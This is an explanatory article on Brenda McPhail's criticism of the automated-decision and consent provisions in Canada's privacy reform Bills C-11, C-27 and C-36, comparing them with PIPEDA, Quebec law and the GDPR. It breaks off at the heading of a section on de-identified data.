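# Brenda McPhail's critique of automated decision-making rules in Canada's privacy reform bills

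## Who is Brenda McPhail, and which privacy bills did she criticize?

Brenda McPhail is a Canadian privacy specialist who criticized two federal bills, C-11 of 2020 and C-27 of 2022, that would have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses. She argued that the bills would let people ask how an automated system had reached a decision about them but not contest the decision. She also argued that the bills relied on individual consent where it offers little control, and that they failed to treat privacy as a human right. Neither bill became law. A third attempt, Bill C-36, has been before Parliament since June 2026.

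McPhail holds a doctorate from the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information. When the first two bills appeared, she directed the privacy, technology and surveillance programme at the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), an independent non-profit. Her work there supported court cases up to the Supreme Court of Canada, law reform and public education, according to the Centre for Free Expression's profile *Brenda McPhail*. By September 2023 she was acting executive director of McMaster University's master's programme in public policy in digital society, according to the Centre's *Brenda McPhail joins CFE Board* (2023). She also served as the programme's director of executive education. She is now senior technology and policy advisor at the office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, a post also listed on her International Association of Privacy Professionals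 speaker page, *Brenda McPhail*. The Ontario office is a provincial regulator, separate from the federal Privacy Commissioner, who oversees the law that all three bills set out to replace.

### The law the bills would replace

That law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament adopted in 2000. It governs personal information that organizations collect, use or disclose in the course of commercial activity, and it also covers employees of federally regulated businesses such as banks and telecommunications companies. Its core is a schedule of "fair information principles" that is not written in the usual language of statutes. In practice, the law relies mainly on consent. An organization normally needs a person's agreement before it collects, uses or discloses their data. The agreement is valid only if it is reasonable to expect the person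 to understand what they are agreeing to, its purpose and its consequences. There are exceptions, for instance for investigations and publicly available information. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate complaints and recommend remedies, but cannot order compliance or impose fines.

Pressure to replace PIPEDA had built for years before the first bill. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2020), in *Bill C-11*, a Library of Parliament summary for legislators, list repeated calls for reform from the Privacy Commissioner and the House of Commons ethics committee. The committee issued two reports in 2018 on the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In 2019 the government published a Digital Charter of ten principles, including control and consent, transparency, and real penalties for violations. Trade added to the pressure. Personal data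 can move freely from the European Union to a country whose protection the European Commission judges adequate. Canada had held that status since 2001, but under an older directive, and the Commission was due to review it under the stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018.

The simplest reason is PIPEDA's age. CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa's public-interest technology law clinic, points out in *Bill C-36* (2026) that PIPEDA was not designed for artificial intelligence, automated decisions, inferred data or large-scale profiling.

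### Three bills in six years

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry tabled Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020. Its main part was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), which would have turned PIPEDA's principles into ordinary statutory rules and kept consent as the default, with new exceptions for business activities. It would also have let the Privacy Commissioner issue orders. A new tribunal could have imposed penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of an organization's global revenue, whichever was higher, and the courts could have imposed fines of up to $25 million or 5% for the most serious offences. The bill died in August 2021, when Parliament dissolved for an election.

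C-11 also brought automated decisions into federal privacy law, through a right to an explanation of how a system had reached a prediction, recommendation or decision. The bills define an automated decision system broadly, as technology that assists or replaces human judgment, using techniques that range from simple rules to neural networks. A bank's software for scoring credit card applications, for example, would count whether it rejected applicants by itself or gave a loan officer a score to consider. A simple program that rejected everyone with a missed payment in the past six months would also count, though most people wouldn't call it AI.

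On 16 June 2022 the government tried again with Bill C-27. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, describe it as C-11's content with some amendments. C-27 also contained a separate AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with duties for those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. The House of Commons sent the bill to its industry committee in April 2023. It got no further than that committee. As Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* recounts, the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, on the 6th of the month. (Prorogation ends a parliamentary session without an election, and it too wipes out pending bills.)

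Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The law firm Fasken's bulletin *Bill C-36* (2026) calls it the third attempt at reform in six years and notes that it still relies on consent. The bill has provisions on automated decisions but no separate AI statute, and it expressly recognizes privacy as a fundamental right, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out.

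Bill C-36 had made little progress by the end of the summer. In late August 2026, Parliament's official status page, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), listed the bill at second reading, when members debate its principle and vote on whether to send it to committee, but recorded no activity at that stage. The House was due back on 21 September, according to Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*. On 19 September, Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, still expected the fall session to decide the bill's fate. It is unclear whether members had begun the second-reading debate by December 2026.

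### How McPhail's view developed

McPhail's criticism developed over four texts. She wrote only the second and third alone, so the other two are weaker evidence of what she herself thought at the time.

The earliest is a November 2020 post giving CCLA's first reaction to C-11. McPhail ran the privacy programme at the time, but the post presents the organization's position. Its tone is cautiously friendly. It compares the bill to a buffet that may or may not add up to a feast, and it puts algorithmic transparency, the right to know how an AI system made a prediction or decision, first in a list of highlights, "some that seem positive, some requiring closer examination". It also welcomes the new enforcement powers. Its only clear regret is that an act with "Charter" in its name did not recognize privacy as a fundamental human right. CCLA called the post a quick look, so its friendly tone should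 not be given much weight.

Daniel Therrien, then the federal Privacy Commissioner, spent longer on the bill and criticized it much more harshly. In a submission to the ethics committee in May 2021, he called C-11 "a step back overall" for privacy. CAN-TECH Law's *Privacy commissioner slams Bill C-11, languishing on the order paper* (2021) sets out his reasons. The bill would have given people less control than before, because it dropped PIPEDA's requirement that they understand the consequences of what they agree to and let organizations describe their purposes vaguely. Therrien also thought that its definition of accountability was close to self-regulation and that some of the new exceptions to consent were too broad. He favoured an exception for legitimate business interests, provided that the law put privacy rights first when the two conflicted.

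Therrien's last complaint concerned remedies. Only a narrow list of violations could lead to administrative penalties, and the list left out breaches of the consent rules. Those breaches would have faced only criminal sanctions, after a process that Therrien estimated could take about seven years; he wanted it to take two at most. He also opposed the new tribunal, which would have heard appeals from his decisions before any court did. He had an institutional interest in opposing the tribunal, since it would have had authority over his office, but the gap in the penalties does not depend on who should enforce them.

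McPhail took up that gap in an article for *The Hill Times*, an Ottawa political newspaper, on 27 October 2021, two months after C-11 had died. CCLA republished it as *Bill C-11 was the gift that needed returning* (2021). McPhail grants that the bill contained, "at first glance", much of what privacy advocates had asked for. Her example of its problems is de-identified data, from which an organization has removed direct identifiers but which someone may still be able to trace to a person. C-11 let organizations de-identify data without consent for three purposes: internal research, a prospective business deal, or disclosure for a socially beneficial purpose. McPhail found no clear answer in the bill on whether de-identifying data for any other purpose required consent or was forbidden altogether.

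She then asked whether C-11 would have prevented recent privacy scandals, or at least made those responsible face real consequences. Her examples were Cambridge Analytica, Clearview AI's supply of facial recognition tools to police, and the use of facial analytics without consent by Cadillac Fairview, a shopping-mall owner. She concluded that it would not, because companies would have found it easier to claim an exception to consent and because consent violations fell outside the administrative penalties. Prevention is a demanding test, and PIPEDA had not prevented the scandals either. Her case on consequences was stronger, since by Therrien's account C-11 would have left only a very slow criminal route for consent violations. In June 2022 she said that C-11 had failed to close the loopholes in the existing law that left the scandals "unpunished and unpunishable".

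McPhail barely discusses automated decisions in the 2021 article. She lists transparency about them among the features that look attractive at first glance, implies that a closer reading would reveal shortcomings there too, and moves on for lack of space. She had not yet published her best-known objection to the automated decision rules under her name.

On 16 June 2022, the day the government tabled C-27, McPhail signed a CCLA post titled *New Privacy Law to be Tabled Today* (2022). She quoted the *Hill Times* article, identifying it as her own, and wrote that CCLA had shared Therrien's opinion that C-11 weakened both privacy protection and the accountability of organizations. She then listed nine hopes for its successor. The fifth was that people should have a right to be told when and how AI makes decisions about them, and "the right to recourse when the AI gets things wrong", including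 when its decisions are discriminatory. CCLA had presented transparency as a highlight eighteen months earlier, but McPhail now treated it as insufficient without recourse.

Her other eight hopes show how broad her criticism of C-11 had become. The first was recognition of privacy as a human right, which she called "unlikely but profoundly important". She also wanted penalties for consent violations, a narrower exception for business activities, and a ban on collecting biometric or genetic information without consent. The rest were "no go" zones for behavioural manipulation based on detailed profiling, special protection for children, coverage of political parties, and rules to keep de-identified and anonymized data covered by the law.

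CCLA had not yet studied C-27 when it expressed these hopes, so the post is a list of C-11's faults rather than a critique of C-27. C-27 did address some of these faults. It treated minors' personal information as sensitive in every case, as Charland and colleagues' 2022 summary shows. But it excluded anonymized data from the act entirely, the opposite of what CCLA had hoped for.

The last text is a brief to the industry committee by Bailey, Burkell and McPhail, in *Submissions on Bill C-27*. Jane Bailey is a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and Jacquelyn Burkell is a professor of information and media studies at Western University. The brief is undated but was probably written between spring and late autumn of 2023. It responds to the referral of the bill that April and refers to submissions that CCLA and others had already made. It also describes McPhail as acting executive director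 at McMaster and on leave from CCLA, which is consistent with her position that September.

Bailey and colleagues conceded that C-27 could bring some improvement, but their main argument went further than anything McPhail had published alone. They held that individual informed consent is necessary but cannot be sufficient, because using one person's data can harm other people and whole groups who never consented. They asked for amendments, broad public consultation, and a review of the new legislation within five years. It is unclear from the brief how much of this shift came from McPhail and how much from her co-authors.

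She also testified on C-27 in person. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #92 for Industry, Science and Technology* lists her as a witness "as an individual", beside the law professors Michael Geist, Vivek Krishnamurthy and Teresa Scassa and the political scientist Colin Bennett. By then Daniel Konikoff, interim director of her old programme, spoke for CCLA. He appeared two meetings later and wrote CCLA's submission on the bill with the staff lawyer Tashi Alford-Duguid. IAPP (2023) reported that November that CCLA had told the committee that the CPPA should name biometrics as sensitive data and that the bill had too many exceptions to consent. Both points had been on McPhail's 2022 list.

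She appears to have made no public statement on C-36. Her job with a provincial regulator may be part of the reason, though this is a guess. Tamir Israel, who now directs the CCLA programme, responded to the bill for CCLA. He acknowledged that it offers some new privacy protections but objected that it also lets businesses ignore consent requirements. CCLA also criticized the absence of any transparency or oversight measures for police's growing reliance on data held by private companies.

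## What could a person learn or contest about an automated decision?

Under Bills C-11 and C-27, a person could have asked a business to explain an automated decision about them, but neither bill required the business to review it. How useful the explanation would have been depends on details that differ between the bills. Suppose a woman applies online for a bank's credit card. The bank's software calculates a score from her income and a credit bureau's file, which wrongly records a missed payment. Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, and she receives a refusal within a minute.

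Under PIPEDA, the law in force, she can ask what personal information the bank holds about her, how it has used the information and who else has received it. If she shows that the missed payment is an error, the bank must correct it. She can also complain to the Privacy Commissioner. But PIPEDA has no rule specifically for automated decisions, so it gives her no express right to learn that software refused her, or why.

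### What C-11 and C-27 required

In both versions of the CPPA, section 62 covered what an organization had to publish about automated decisions, and section 63 covered what it had to tell an individual who asked. A marked-up comparison by Fasken shows that section 62 hardly changed between the bills. It required an organization to publish, in plain language, a "general account" of how it used any automated decision system whose results could have a "significant impact" on people. The bank might have stated on its website that it uses software to assess card applications, but the applicant could not have told from this whether software had decided her own case.

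Section 63 changed more. Under C-11, an organization had to explain, on request, any automated prediction, recommendation or decision about a person, however trivial, and how it had obtained the personal information behind it. The "significant impact" threshold applied only to the published account. C-27 extended it to individual explanations, so a person could demand one only if the result could have a significant impact on them.

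C-27 also required a fuller explanation, covering the type of personal information used, its source, and "the reasons or principal factors" that led to the result. C-11 had no such list. In its May 2021 submission on C-11, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada interpreted that bill to mean that people would learn what the decision was and where the data had come from, but not which data mattered or how they affected the decision. On that reading, the bank could have told the applicant only that its system predicted a high risk of default from credit bureau data. Under C-27, if her payment history was a main reason, the bank would also have had to tell her that, and she would have known where to look for the error.

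So C-27 gave fewer people a right to an explanation but made the explanation more useful. The refused applicant is better off, since a credit refusal would very probably count as significant, but someone with a smaller grievance is worse off. Suppose the bank's marketing software never showed the same woman an advertisement for a cheaper card because it predicted that she would be an unprofitable customer. C-11 would have let her ask why. In its April 2023 submission on C-27, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner warned that the new threshold would probably exclude online advertising and personalized news feeds. The Office wanted the threshold removed from section 63 but accepted it for the published account, where it thought the limit fairly balanced openness against the work required of organizations.

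The procedure was much the same in both bills. The applicant had to ask in writing, and the bank had to respond within 30 days, or 60 if it needed time for consultations or the shorter deadline would unreasonably disrupt its work. It had to use plain language and could charge only a minimal fee, which it had to tell her about first. If it missed the deadline, this would have counted as a refusal, and she would normally have had six months to complain to the Privacy Commissioner.

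Suppose the bank answers properly and she spots the false missed payment. Section 71 would have required the bank to correct the error once she had proved it and, where appropriate, to send the correction to others with access to the data. If she and the bank disagreed, the bank would have had to record the disagreement and, where appropriate, tell those others about it. Under section 73, she could have complained to the bank, which would have had to investigate and make any necessary changes to its policies, practices and procedures. Under section 82, she could have complained to the Commissioner.

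However, both complaint routes concerned breaches of the privacy rules. A bank that had taken reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, corrected the error and explained the refusal would have complied with those rules, even if it did not reverse the refusal. Neither section 62 nor section 63 required it to score her again. She could have reapplied with the corrected file, which is a tolerable remedy for a refused credit card but a much poorer one when the decision is about a job that has since gone to someone else.

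### McPhail's two objections

On the day the government tabled C-27, McPhail demanded transparency in a CCLA post, along with "the right to recourse when the AI gets things wrong, including for discriminatory decisions." The bill met only part of this demand. It offered only an explanation of how a system had reached a result, and only to people who knew enough to ask for one.

One of the joint brief's two complaints about section 63 is that C-27 did not define a "significant" impact. This is a fair criticism, especially since section 58 of the same bill, on data breaches, gave examples of "significant harm", including humiliation, damage to reputation and harm to a person's credit record. The drafters could have written a similar list for automated decisions. Without one, each organization would have been the first to judge whether its own system had a significant impact, and a person who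 disagreed would have had to complain. The card applicant would probably have won such a dispute, but someone who received the card with an unusually low limit might not have.

The other complaint is that C-27 offered no recourse beyond an explanation. Bailey and colleagues suggested letting people ask a human decision-maker to reconsider an automated recommendation or decision, which they said would go "some way" toward fixing the problem. Their wording slightly overstates the gap, because the applicant could have corrected her data and complained about a breach of the rules. But she could not have challenged the refusal itself, and McPhail had asked for a way to do that. The brief also calls the provision a "slightly modified" version of C-11's, which is a little unfair because it mentions the new threshold but not the new list of what an explanation had to contain.

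The Office of the Privacy Commissioner had made the same argument about recourse in May 2021, a year before McPhail's post. It recommended a right to contest automated decisions, arguing that they can rest on inaccurate data, reflect bias, or reach a result that a human would find inappropriate. It also explained that the right to withdraw consent is no substitute, because withdrawal is all or nothing. If the applicant withdraws her consent, the bank stops using her data and she still has no card. A right to contest would let her dispute the refusal while her application stayed open.

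In its main recommendation on automated decisions in April 2023, the office asked for wider explanations but did not repeat the call for a right to contest. However, its index of briefing notes on C-27, dated October 2023, has a separate entry on that right (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2023).

Human reconsideration would help most where the software has missed something a person would easily see, such as a letter from the credit bureau admitting its mistake. It would help less against discrimination. Suppose the software marks down applicants from certain postal codes, and most people in those areas belong to one ethnic group. An employee reviewing one refusal may see only a low score and a lawful-looking list of factors, because the pattern appears only across many applications. The applicant could complain under the Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers banks, and an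 explanation listing her postal code as a principal factor would be useful evidence. The human review proposed in the brief is therefore not enough to provide the recourse against discriminatory decisions that McPhail demands.

Sara Eve Levac, a lawyer at the Quebec consumer group Option consommateurs, told the House industry committee that applicants may not know that a decision about them was automated. A right that depends on a request is of little use to them. The card applicant could have sent the bank a request without knowing whether software was involved, and section 63 would have required the bank to answer if it was, but few people who receive a form letter would think to do this. In her 2022 post, McPhail asked for people to be told when AI makes decisions about them, but the joint brief's passage on automated decisions leaves this out and deals mainly with what happens after the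 explanation.

### Europe and Quebec

Bailey and colleagues compared C-27 with Article 22 of the GDPR and concluded that it fell "well short". They quoted the article's first paragraph, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European law is less strict than this paragraph suggests on its own.

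Article 22 makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A European bank could argue that instant scoring is necessary for a card contract, or it could ask applicants to agree to it, so an applicant couldn't count on avoiding the software. But where the bank relies on a contract or consent, the article's third paragraph requires it to at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. C-27 lacked this recourse, and the third paragraph supports McPhail's case better than the one the brief quoted.

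The word "solely" weakens the European rule. Suppose the bank's software only recommends a refusal, and a loan officer reads the recommendation and makes the decision. Article 22 may then not apply. Section 63 of C-27 would have entitled the applicant to an explanation of the recommendation, because the CPPA covered technology that assists human judgment as well as technology that replaces it.

The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this difference. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to make a contract. Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer nearly always follows the score, but probably not when the officer weighs it against other evidence.

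The GDPR is also stronger on notice. Organizations that make decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people so when they collect the data, and must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The two laws are closer in how vaguely they use "significant" than the brief implies, because the GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect either. Recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. That would cover the card applicant, but it leaves unclear whether getting a low credit limit or not being shown an advertisement would count.

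Since September 2023, section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act has covered decisions based exclusively on automated processing. Banks are federally regulated, so suppose the applicant goes to a Quebec credit union instead. By the time it gives her the result, the credit union must have told her that the decision was automated, which deals directly with Levac's problem. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, what the reasons and main factors behind the decision were, and that she has a right to have the information corrected. She must also have a chance to submit observations to an employee who can review the decision. If a loan officer had made a real decision with the software's help, section 12.1 would give her none of these rights.

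C-27 would therefore have let a person ask about a wider range of systems than either law, but it was weaker on notice and on what the person could do with the answer. The brief is right about recourse, which mattered most to McPhail, but its comparison is too simple as a general ranking of the two laws.

### Too broad or too narrow?

Businesses had the opposite worry. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, argued in a series of posts on C-27 that the bill kept many of C-11's problems and added new ones. In *CPPA problems and criticisms automated decision making*, Sookman (2022) included the rules on automated decisions among these problems.

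Businesses have some grounds to complain about the bill's wording. C-27's definition of an automated decision system ended with "or other technique", so it could have covered a spreadsheet formula that ranks customers. The duty to explain also applied to predictions and recommendations that staff had ignored, if those outputs could have had a significant impact. The protection for business secrets was unclear too, because section 70 let an organization withhold personal information if access to it would reveal confidential commercial information, but did not mention explanations. A bank might reasonably have asked whether it would have to disclose how its scoring model worked.

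The burden looks manageable for credit decisions. The bank can tell the applicant that a missed payment lowered her score without revealing how many points she lost. American lenders already have to give refused applicants the specific main reasons. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner argued in 2021 that some meaningful explanation is always possible without revealing trade secrets. It proposed that an explanation should at least cover the type of information used, why it is relevant and its likely effect on the person. Businesses have a stronger case when a model is so complex that its makers cannot easily identify the main factors themselves, and a stronger case still against C-11, which had no threshold for explanations.

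The Commissioner thought C-27 was too narrow because its rules covered predictions, recommendations and decisions but did not expressly mention profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The GDPR and the newer laws in California and Quebec do mention it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner conceded in April 2023 that profiling might be covered as a kind of prediction, but it feared that the ambiguity would leave data brokers less open to scrutiny. Suppose a broker had labelled the card applicant "financially stretched" and sold the label to lenders, probably without her knowing that the broker existed. The broker could have argued that it had only described her and had not predicted or decided anything.

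### What Bill C-36 would change

Bill C-36 keeps much of this design. An organization would still publish a general account of its automated decision systems and explain individual results on request, with the same required contents as in C-27. Profiling is still missing from the list in section 63. The threshold has changed from a "significant impact" to a "legal or similarly significant effect", which closely follows the GDPR. Section 63 doesn't define the phrase, but lawyers could look to European cases and to Recital 71's example of a credit refusal. The new wording may be narrower, since it invites a comparison with legal effects.

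The main addition, section 63(6), would require an organization to let the person make written representations to an employee "who is able to review" the prediction, recommendation or decision. This is very close to Quebec's rule, and the French versions share the phrase *en mesure de réviser*, so the federal drafters probably borrowed it. But Quebec's rule covers only decisions, while C-36 also covers recommendations and predictions. A loan applicant could therefore write to the bank even if a loan officer had made the final decision with the help of a score.

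The table compares what she could expect under each law, with the Quebec credit union in place of the bank where needed.

| Law | Notice that software was used | Explanation on request | Response to the decision | Applies if a loan officer decides with a score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | None specific to automation | No specific right | Correct data; complain | General rights only |
| C-11 | General published account | The result and how the lender obtained the data | Correct data; complain | Yes |
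| C-27 | General published account | Type and source of data; reasons or principal factors | Correct data; complain | Yes |
| Quebec | Individual notice by the time of the decision | Data used; reasons, main factors and parameters | Submit observations to staff able to review | No |
| GDPR | Notice when the lender collects data | Meaningful information about the logic | Human intervention; right to contest | Only if the lender draws strongly on the score |
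| C-36 | General published account | Same as C-27 | Written representations to staff able to review | Yes |

C-36 would meet much of McPhail's demand. Unlike the two earlier federal bills, it would let the applicant put her case to a person at the bank who can review the refusal. She could send the credit bureau's letter and ask for a new decision.

It is much less clear that the employee would have to do anything with the representations. Section 63(6) requires the bank to give her an opportunity to make them to an employee who can review the decision, but it does not expressly require that employee to carry out a review, reply, give reasons or change a wrong result. The 30-day deadline in section 67 may not apply either, because it covers requests under section 63, and representations are not obviously requests. She could complain to the Commissioner that the bank had broken the law if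 it gave her no one to write to, but she would have trouble identifying a breach if an employee read her letter and filed it.

A regulator could read C-36 more generously, so that a human could be required to take a second look at a decision on request, since an opportunity to write to someone who may ignore the letter is worth very little. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner described Quebec's rule this way when it was still a bill. But an applicant would have to rely on that interpretation, whereas the GDPR expressly gives her the right to contest a fully automated refusal.

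Section 63(6) also leaves notice unclear. Unlike the right to an explanation, it does not say that the person must ask first. The bank might have to offer the opportunity to everyone affected by a covered decision, which would in practice tell them that software was involved, or only to people who have already asked for an explanation. Parliament could settle both questions with short amendments requiring notice with the decision, as in Quebec, and requiring the employee to reconsider the case and answer with reasons by a fixed date.

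## Why does McPhail say consent cannot protect people from data-driven AI?

McPhail and her co-authors argue that consent covers only the person who gives it, while AI systems use that person's data to draw conclusions about other people too. Under the individual informed consent model, an organization tells each person what it plans to do with their data, and the person agrees or refuses. Bailey and colleagues want to keep this model because it respects people's right to make decisions about their own lives. They point out, though, that people have little choice but to click "I agree" when education, work and basic communication depend on it. They also describe five problems with relying on consent and think stronger consent rules could solve only two.

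### The five limits

Suppose a woman joins a supermarket's loyalty programme and lets the chain record what she buys in exchange for discounts.

A shopper who joins a grocery chain's loyalty program has to decide when she signs up whether to accept uses of her data that nobody can foresee. If she joined in 2015, she could hardly have expected the chain to train an AI model on her purchases ten years later. Her data can also reveal things she never agreed to disclose. She consented to a record of her groceries, but that record may show that she is pregnant or keeps a religious diet.

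Her data can also expose other people. If she buys sugar-free food and glucose tablets for her husband, the chain may work out that he has diabetes without his consent. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a photo posted online, which can reveal information about everyone in it. Facial recognition makes this worse because it can identify them.

The two remaining problems concern groups. First, an organization can pool data from many consenting people and draw conclusions about everyone who shares a characteristic such as race or gender. The brief's example is genetic information. In the supermarket's case, an insurer might buy an analysis of how members of one ethnic group eat and raise prices for the whole group, including people who never joined the programme. Second, an algorithm might create a new group. It might find that people who shop after 11 p.m. and buy the cheapest bread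 tend to pay their bills late, and a lender might then treat all of them as bad risks. They would not know that they belonged to the group, and human rights law does not prohibit discrimination based on when people shop.

Better consent could help with later uses and with inferences about the woman herself, because she is the person at risk and the chain can ask her. It could request fresh consent before each new use and tell her what it expects to infer. But she may not read the request, and the chain may not know what it can infer until it has analysed the data. In the other three problems, the chain asks people other than those at risk. Her husband cannot refuse on her form. A late-night shopper who refuses to join gains little, because the lender can build its model from other people's data and needs only a few facts about him to apply it.

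Bailey and colleagues connect these problems to equality. They describe a First Nations man whom a Canadian Tire store flagged as a shoplifter after a false facial recognition match. British Columbia's privacy commissioner found that Canadian Tire dealers had broken provincial privacy law by using the technology, and Bailey and colleagues conclude that the discrimination could not have happened without the privacy violation. The case supports their claim that weak privacy protection can lead to unequal treatment. It is weaker evidence that consent is insufficient, because the stores had broken existing law. The loyalty programme is a harder case for the consent model, since everyone the chain asked may have agreed.

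### How much can a model infer?

The brief cites Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) in a footnote to support its claim about inference. The researchers studied about 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, personal details and psychological test results. They compressed the Likes into fewer patterns and used standard regression to predict each person's traits. Given one Black and one white volunteer, the model could tell which was which 95% of the time. The figure was 88% for gay and straight men and 85% for Democrats and Republicans, but only 60% for whether a volunteer's parents had separated before the volunteer turned 21. Few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly about being gay, so the model relied mostly on less obvious Likes.

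These figures are easy to misread, because telling one gay man from one straight man is easier than finding the gay men in a crowd. Suppose 50 men in 1,000 are gay, and a model of about this quality classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men as gay, so more than four-fifths of the men it flagged would be straight. Bailey and colleagues' claim that such methods can "accurately predict" sensitive traits is true of some traits but too strong for others. Wrong predictions can also cause harm, because an employer could discriminate against a man whom the model had wrongly labelled as gay.

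The 2013 method needed a large set of labelled examples for each trait, but language models do not. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess traits such as location, income, age and sex. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the labels assigned by human readers about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human work. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models can probably do better.

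Newer research uses language models to identify people, not just to guess their traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models match pseudonymous accounts to real people or to the same person's other accounts. In their best result, the models found 68% of the correct matches, and nine out of ten matches they proposed were correct. Older methods found almost none. Because the researchers needed cases with known answers, some of their subjects were people who had openly linked their accounts, and the researchers removed those links before testing. More careful people may be harder to identify. Even so, the brief's concern about inference is much better supported now than in 2023, since anyone with access to a good language model can try this on a few pages of text.

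### Would C-11 have stopped the scandals?

McPhail thought the first bill weakened consent further. Its new exceptions would let organizations collect or use personal data without a person's knowledge or consent for a list of business activities, including delivering a product the person had requested, keeping networks secure and reducing the organization's commercial risk. The list also included activities for which getting consent would be "impracticable" because the organization had no direct relationship with the person. In her 2021 article, republished by CCLA, McPhail wrote that this clause brought to mind Clearview AI, which had collected billions of images from the internet without consent to build its facial recognition service. In a question to the House recorded on openparliament.ca, the MP Charlie Angus said that Therrien believed the bill would protect companies like Clearview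 over the rights of Canadians.

The clause was worrying but had limits that McPhail did not mention. Fasken's marked-up comparison shows that, for every business activity on the list, a reasonable person had to expect the collection or use, and the organization could not be trying to influence the person's behaviour or decisions. The exception also did not cover disclosing data to anyone else.

McPhail thought C-11 would not have prevented the three scandals, partly because companies could more easily have claimed an exception to consent. Given these conditions, the bill's wording gives that reason only weak support.

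Clearview had the best chance of using the exception, since it had no relationship with the people in its photos. But its claim would probably have failed, because few people who post a holiday picture expect a company to add their face to a police search tool, and because Clearview disclosed its results to the police. The law professor Teresa Scassa later identified what may be a more serious loophole. In October 2023, she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that C-27's exception for publicly available information depended on regulations, which a government could widen to cover social media (*Evidence*, 2023). C-11 contained the same exception.

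The Cambridge Analytica case is a clear example of one person's consent exposing others. A personality quiz app collected data from the people who installed it and from their Facebook friends. Fewer than 300 Canadians installed it, but it may have exposed the data of more than 600,000. C-11's business exception to consent would not have covered Facebook, which disclosed the data, or Cambridge Analytica, whose purpose was to influence voters. Cadillac Fairview put cameras in shopping-mall directories and used software to estimate visitors' age and gender. It would also still have needed consent, because a reasonable shopper looking for a store does not expect the directory to analyse their face.

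C-11 would therefore probably have left all three practices unlawful. McPhail has a stronger case about the consequences, given the gap in the administrative penalties, but she overstates it too. Under C-11, the Privacy Commissioner could have ordered the companies to stop, which PIPEDA does not allow, and the bill would have created a right to sue for damages. It lacked a quick fine large enough to deter companies.

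### Consent in C-27

In C-27, the government replaced the clauses on direct relationships and commercial risk with a legitimate interest exception. An organization could collect or use data without the person's knowledge or consent if its interest outweighed any potential adverse effect on them. The two older conditions on reasonable expectations and influence still applied. The organization also had to identify the likely harms, take reasonable steps to reduce them and keep a record for the Commissioner.

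McPhail told the committee that this exception was the worst in the bill and that Parliament should remove it. Her main objection was that a business would weigh its own interest against the harm to its customers. This alone is not unusual, since any organization must first judge for itself whether it is obeying a law, and the Commissioner could have disagreed with the result. The bigger difficulty is that Canada's system relies heavily on complaints, and people rarely complain about collection they do not know about. McPhail also cited the Right2YourFace coalition's warning that companies might use the exception to justify and hide facial recognition.

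Her criticism of the rule on new purposes is less convincing. Section 12(4) required an organization to record any new purpose before using data for it. Bailey and colleagues took this to mean that recording the purpose was enough, and called it a "bait and switch". McPhail repeated the point in her testimony and asked how often people go back to a business a year later to see whether it has changed its mind. But section 14(1) required valid consent for a new purpose unless an exception applied, as the side-by-side text in Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) shows. The supermarket could not have started selling purchase histories to insurers just by recording the new purpose.

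The exceptions to consent still left a large gap. One of them, section 21, let an organization use de-identified data for internal research, analysis and development without consent. A supermarket, for example, could probably have removed its customers' names and trained a model on their purchases without asking them. Section 21 is much closer than section 12(4) to the concern raised in the brief about unforeseeable uses.

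The complaint about understanding is also partly right. C-27 replaced PIPEDA's test of whether a person would understand what they agree to and its consequences. It instead required an organization to supply certain information, including any reasonably foreseeable consequences, in language that its customers could reasonably be expected to understand. Bailey and colleagues were therefore not quite right that the bill had removed the language of understanding. But a customer can understand every word of "we use your purchases to develop predictive models" and not know what this could mean for her insurance. PIPEDA's test deals with that problem more directly.

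C-27 also kept implied consent, which an organization infers from the circumstances when the data is not very sensitive and the person would expect its use. The brief called for all consent to be explicit, as the GDPR requires, if the law also allowed business exceptions. Scassa agreed, explaining that implied consent made sense in PIPEDA, which had no legitimate interest exception, but that keeping both would let businesses choose implied consent to avoid the exception's conditions. The bill did call implied consent "not appropriate" for activities covered by the exception, but the law professor Michael Geist noted that breaking this rule carried no penalty.

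### De-identified and anonymized data

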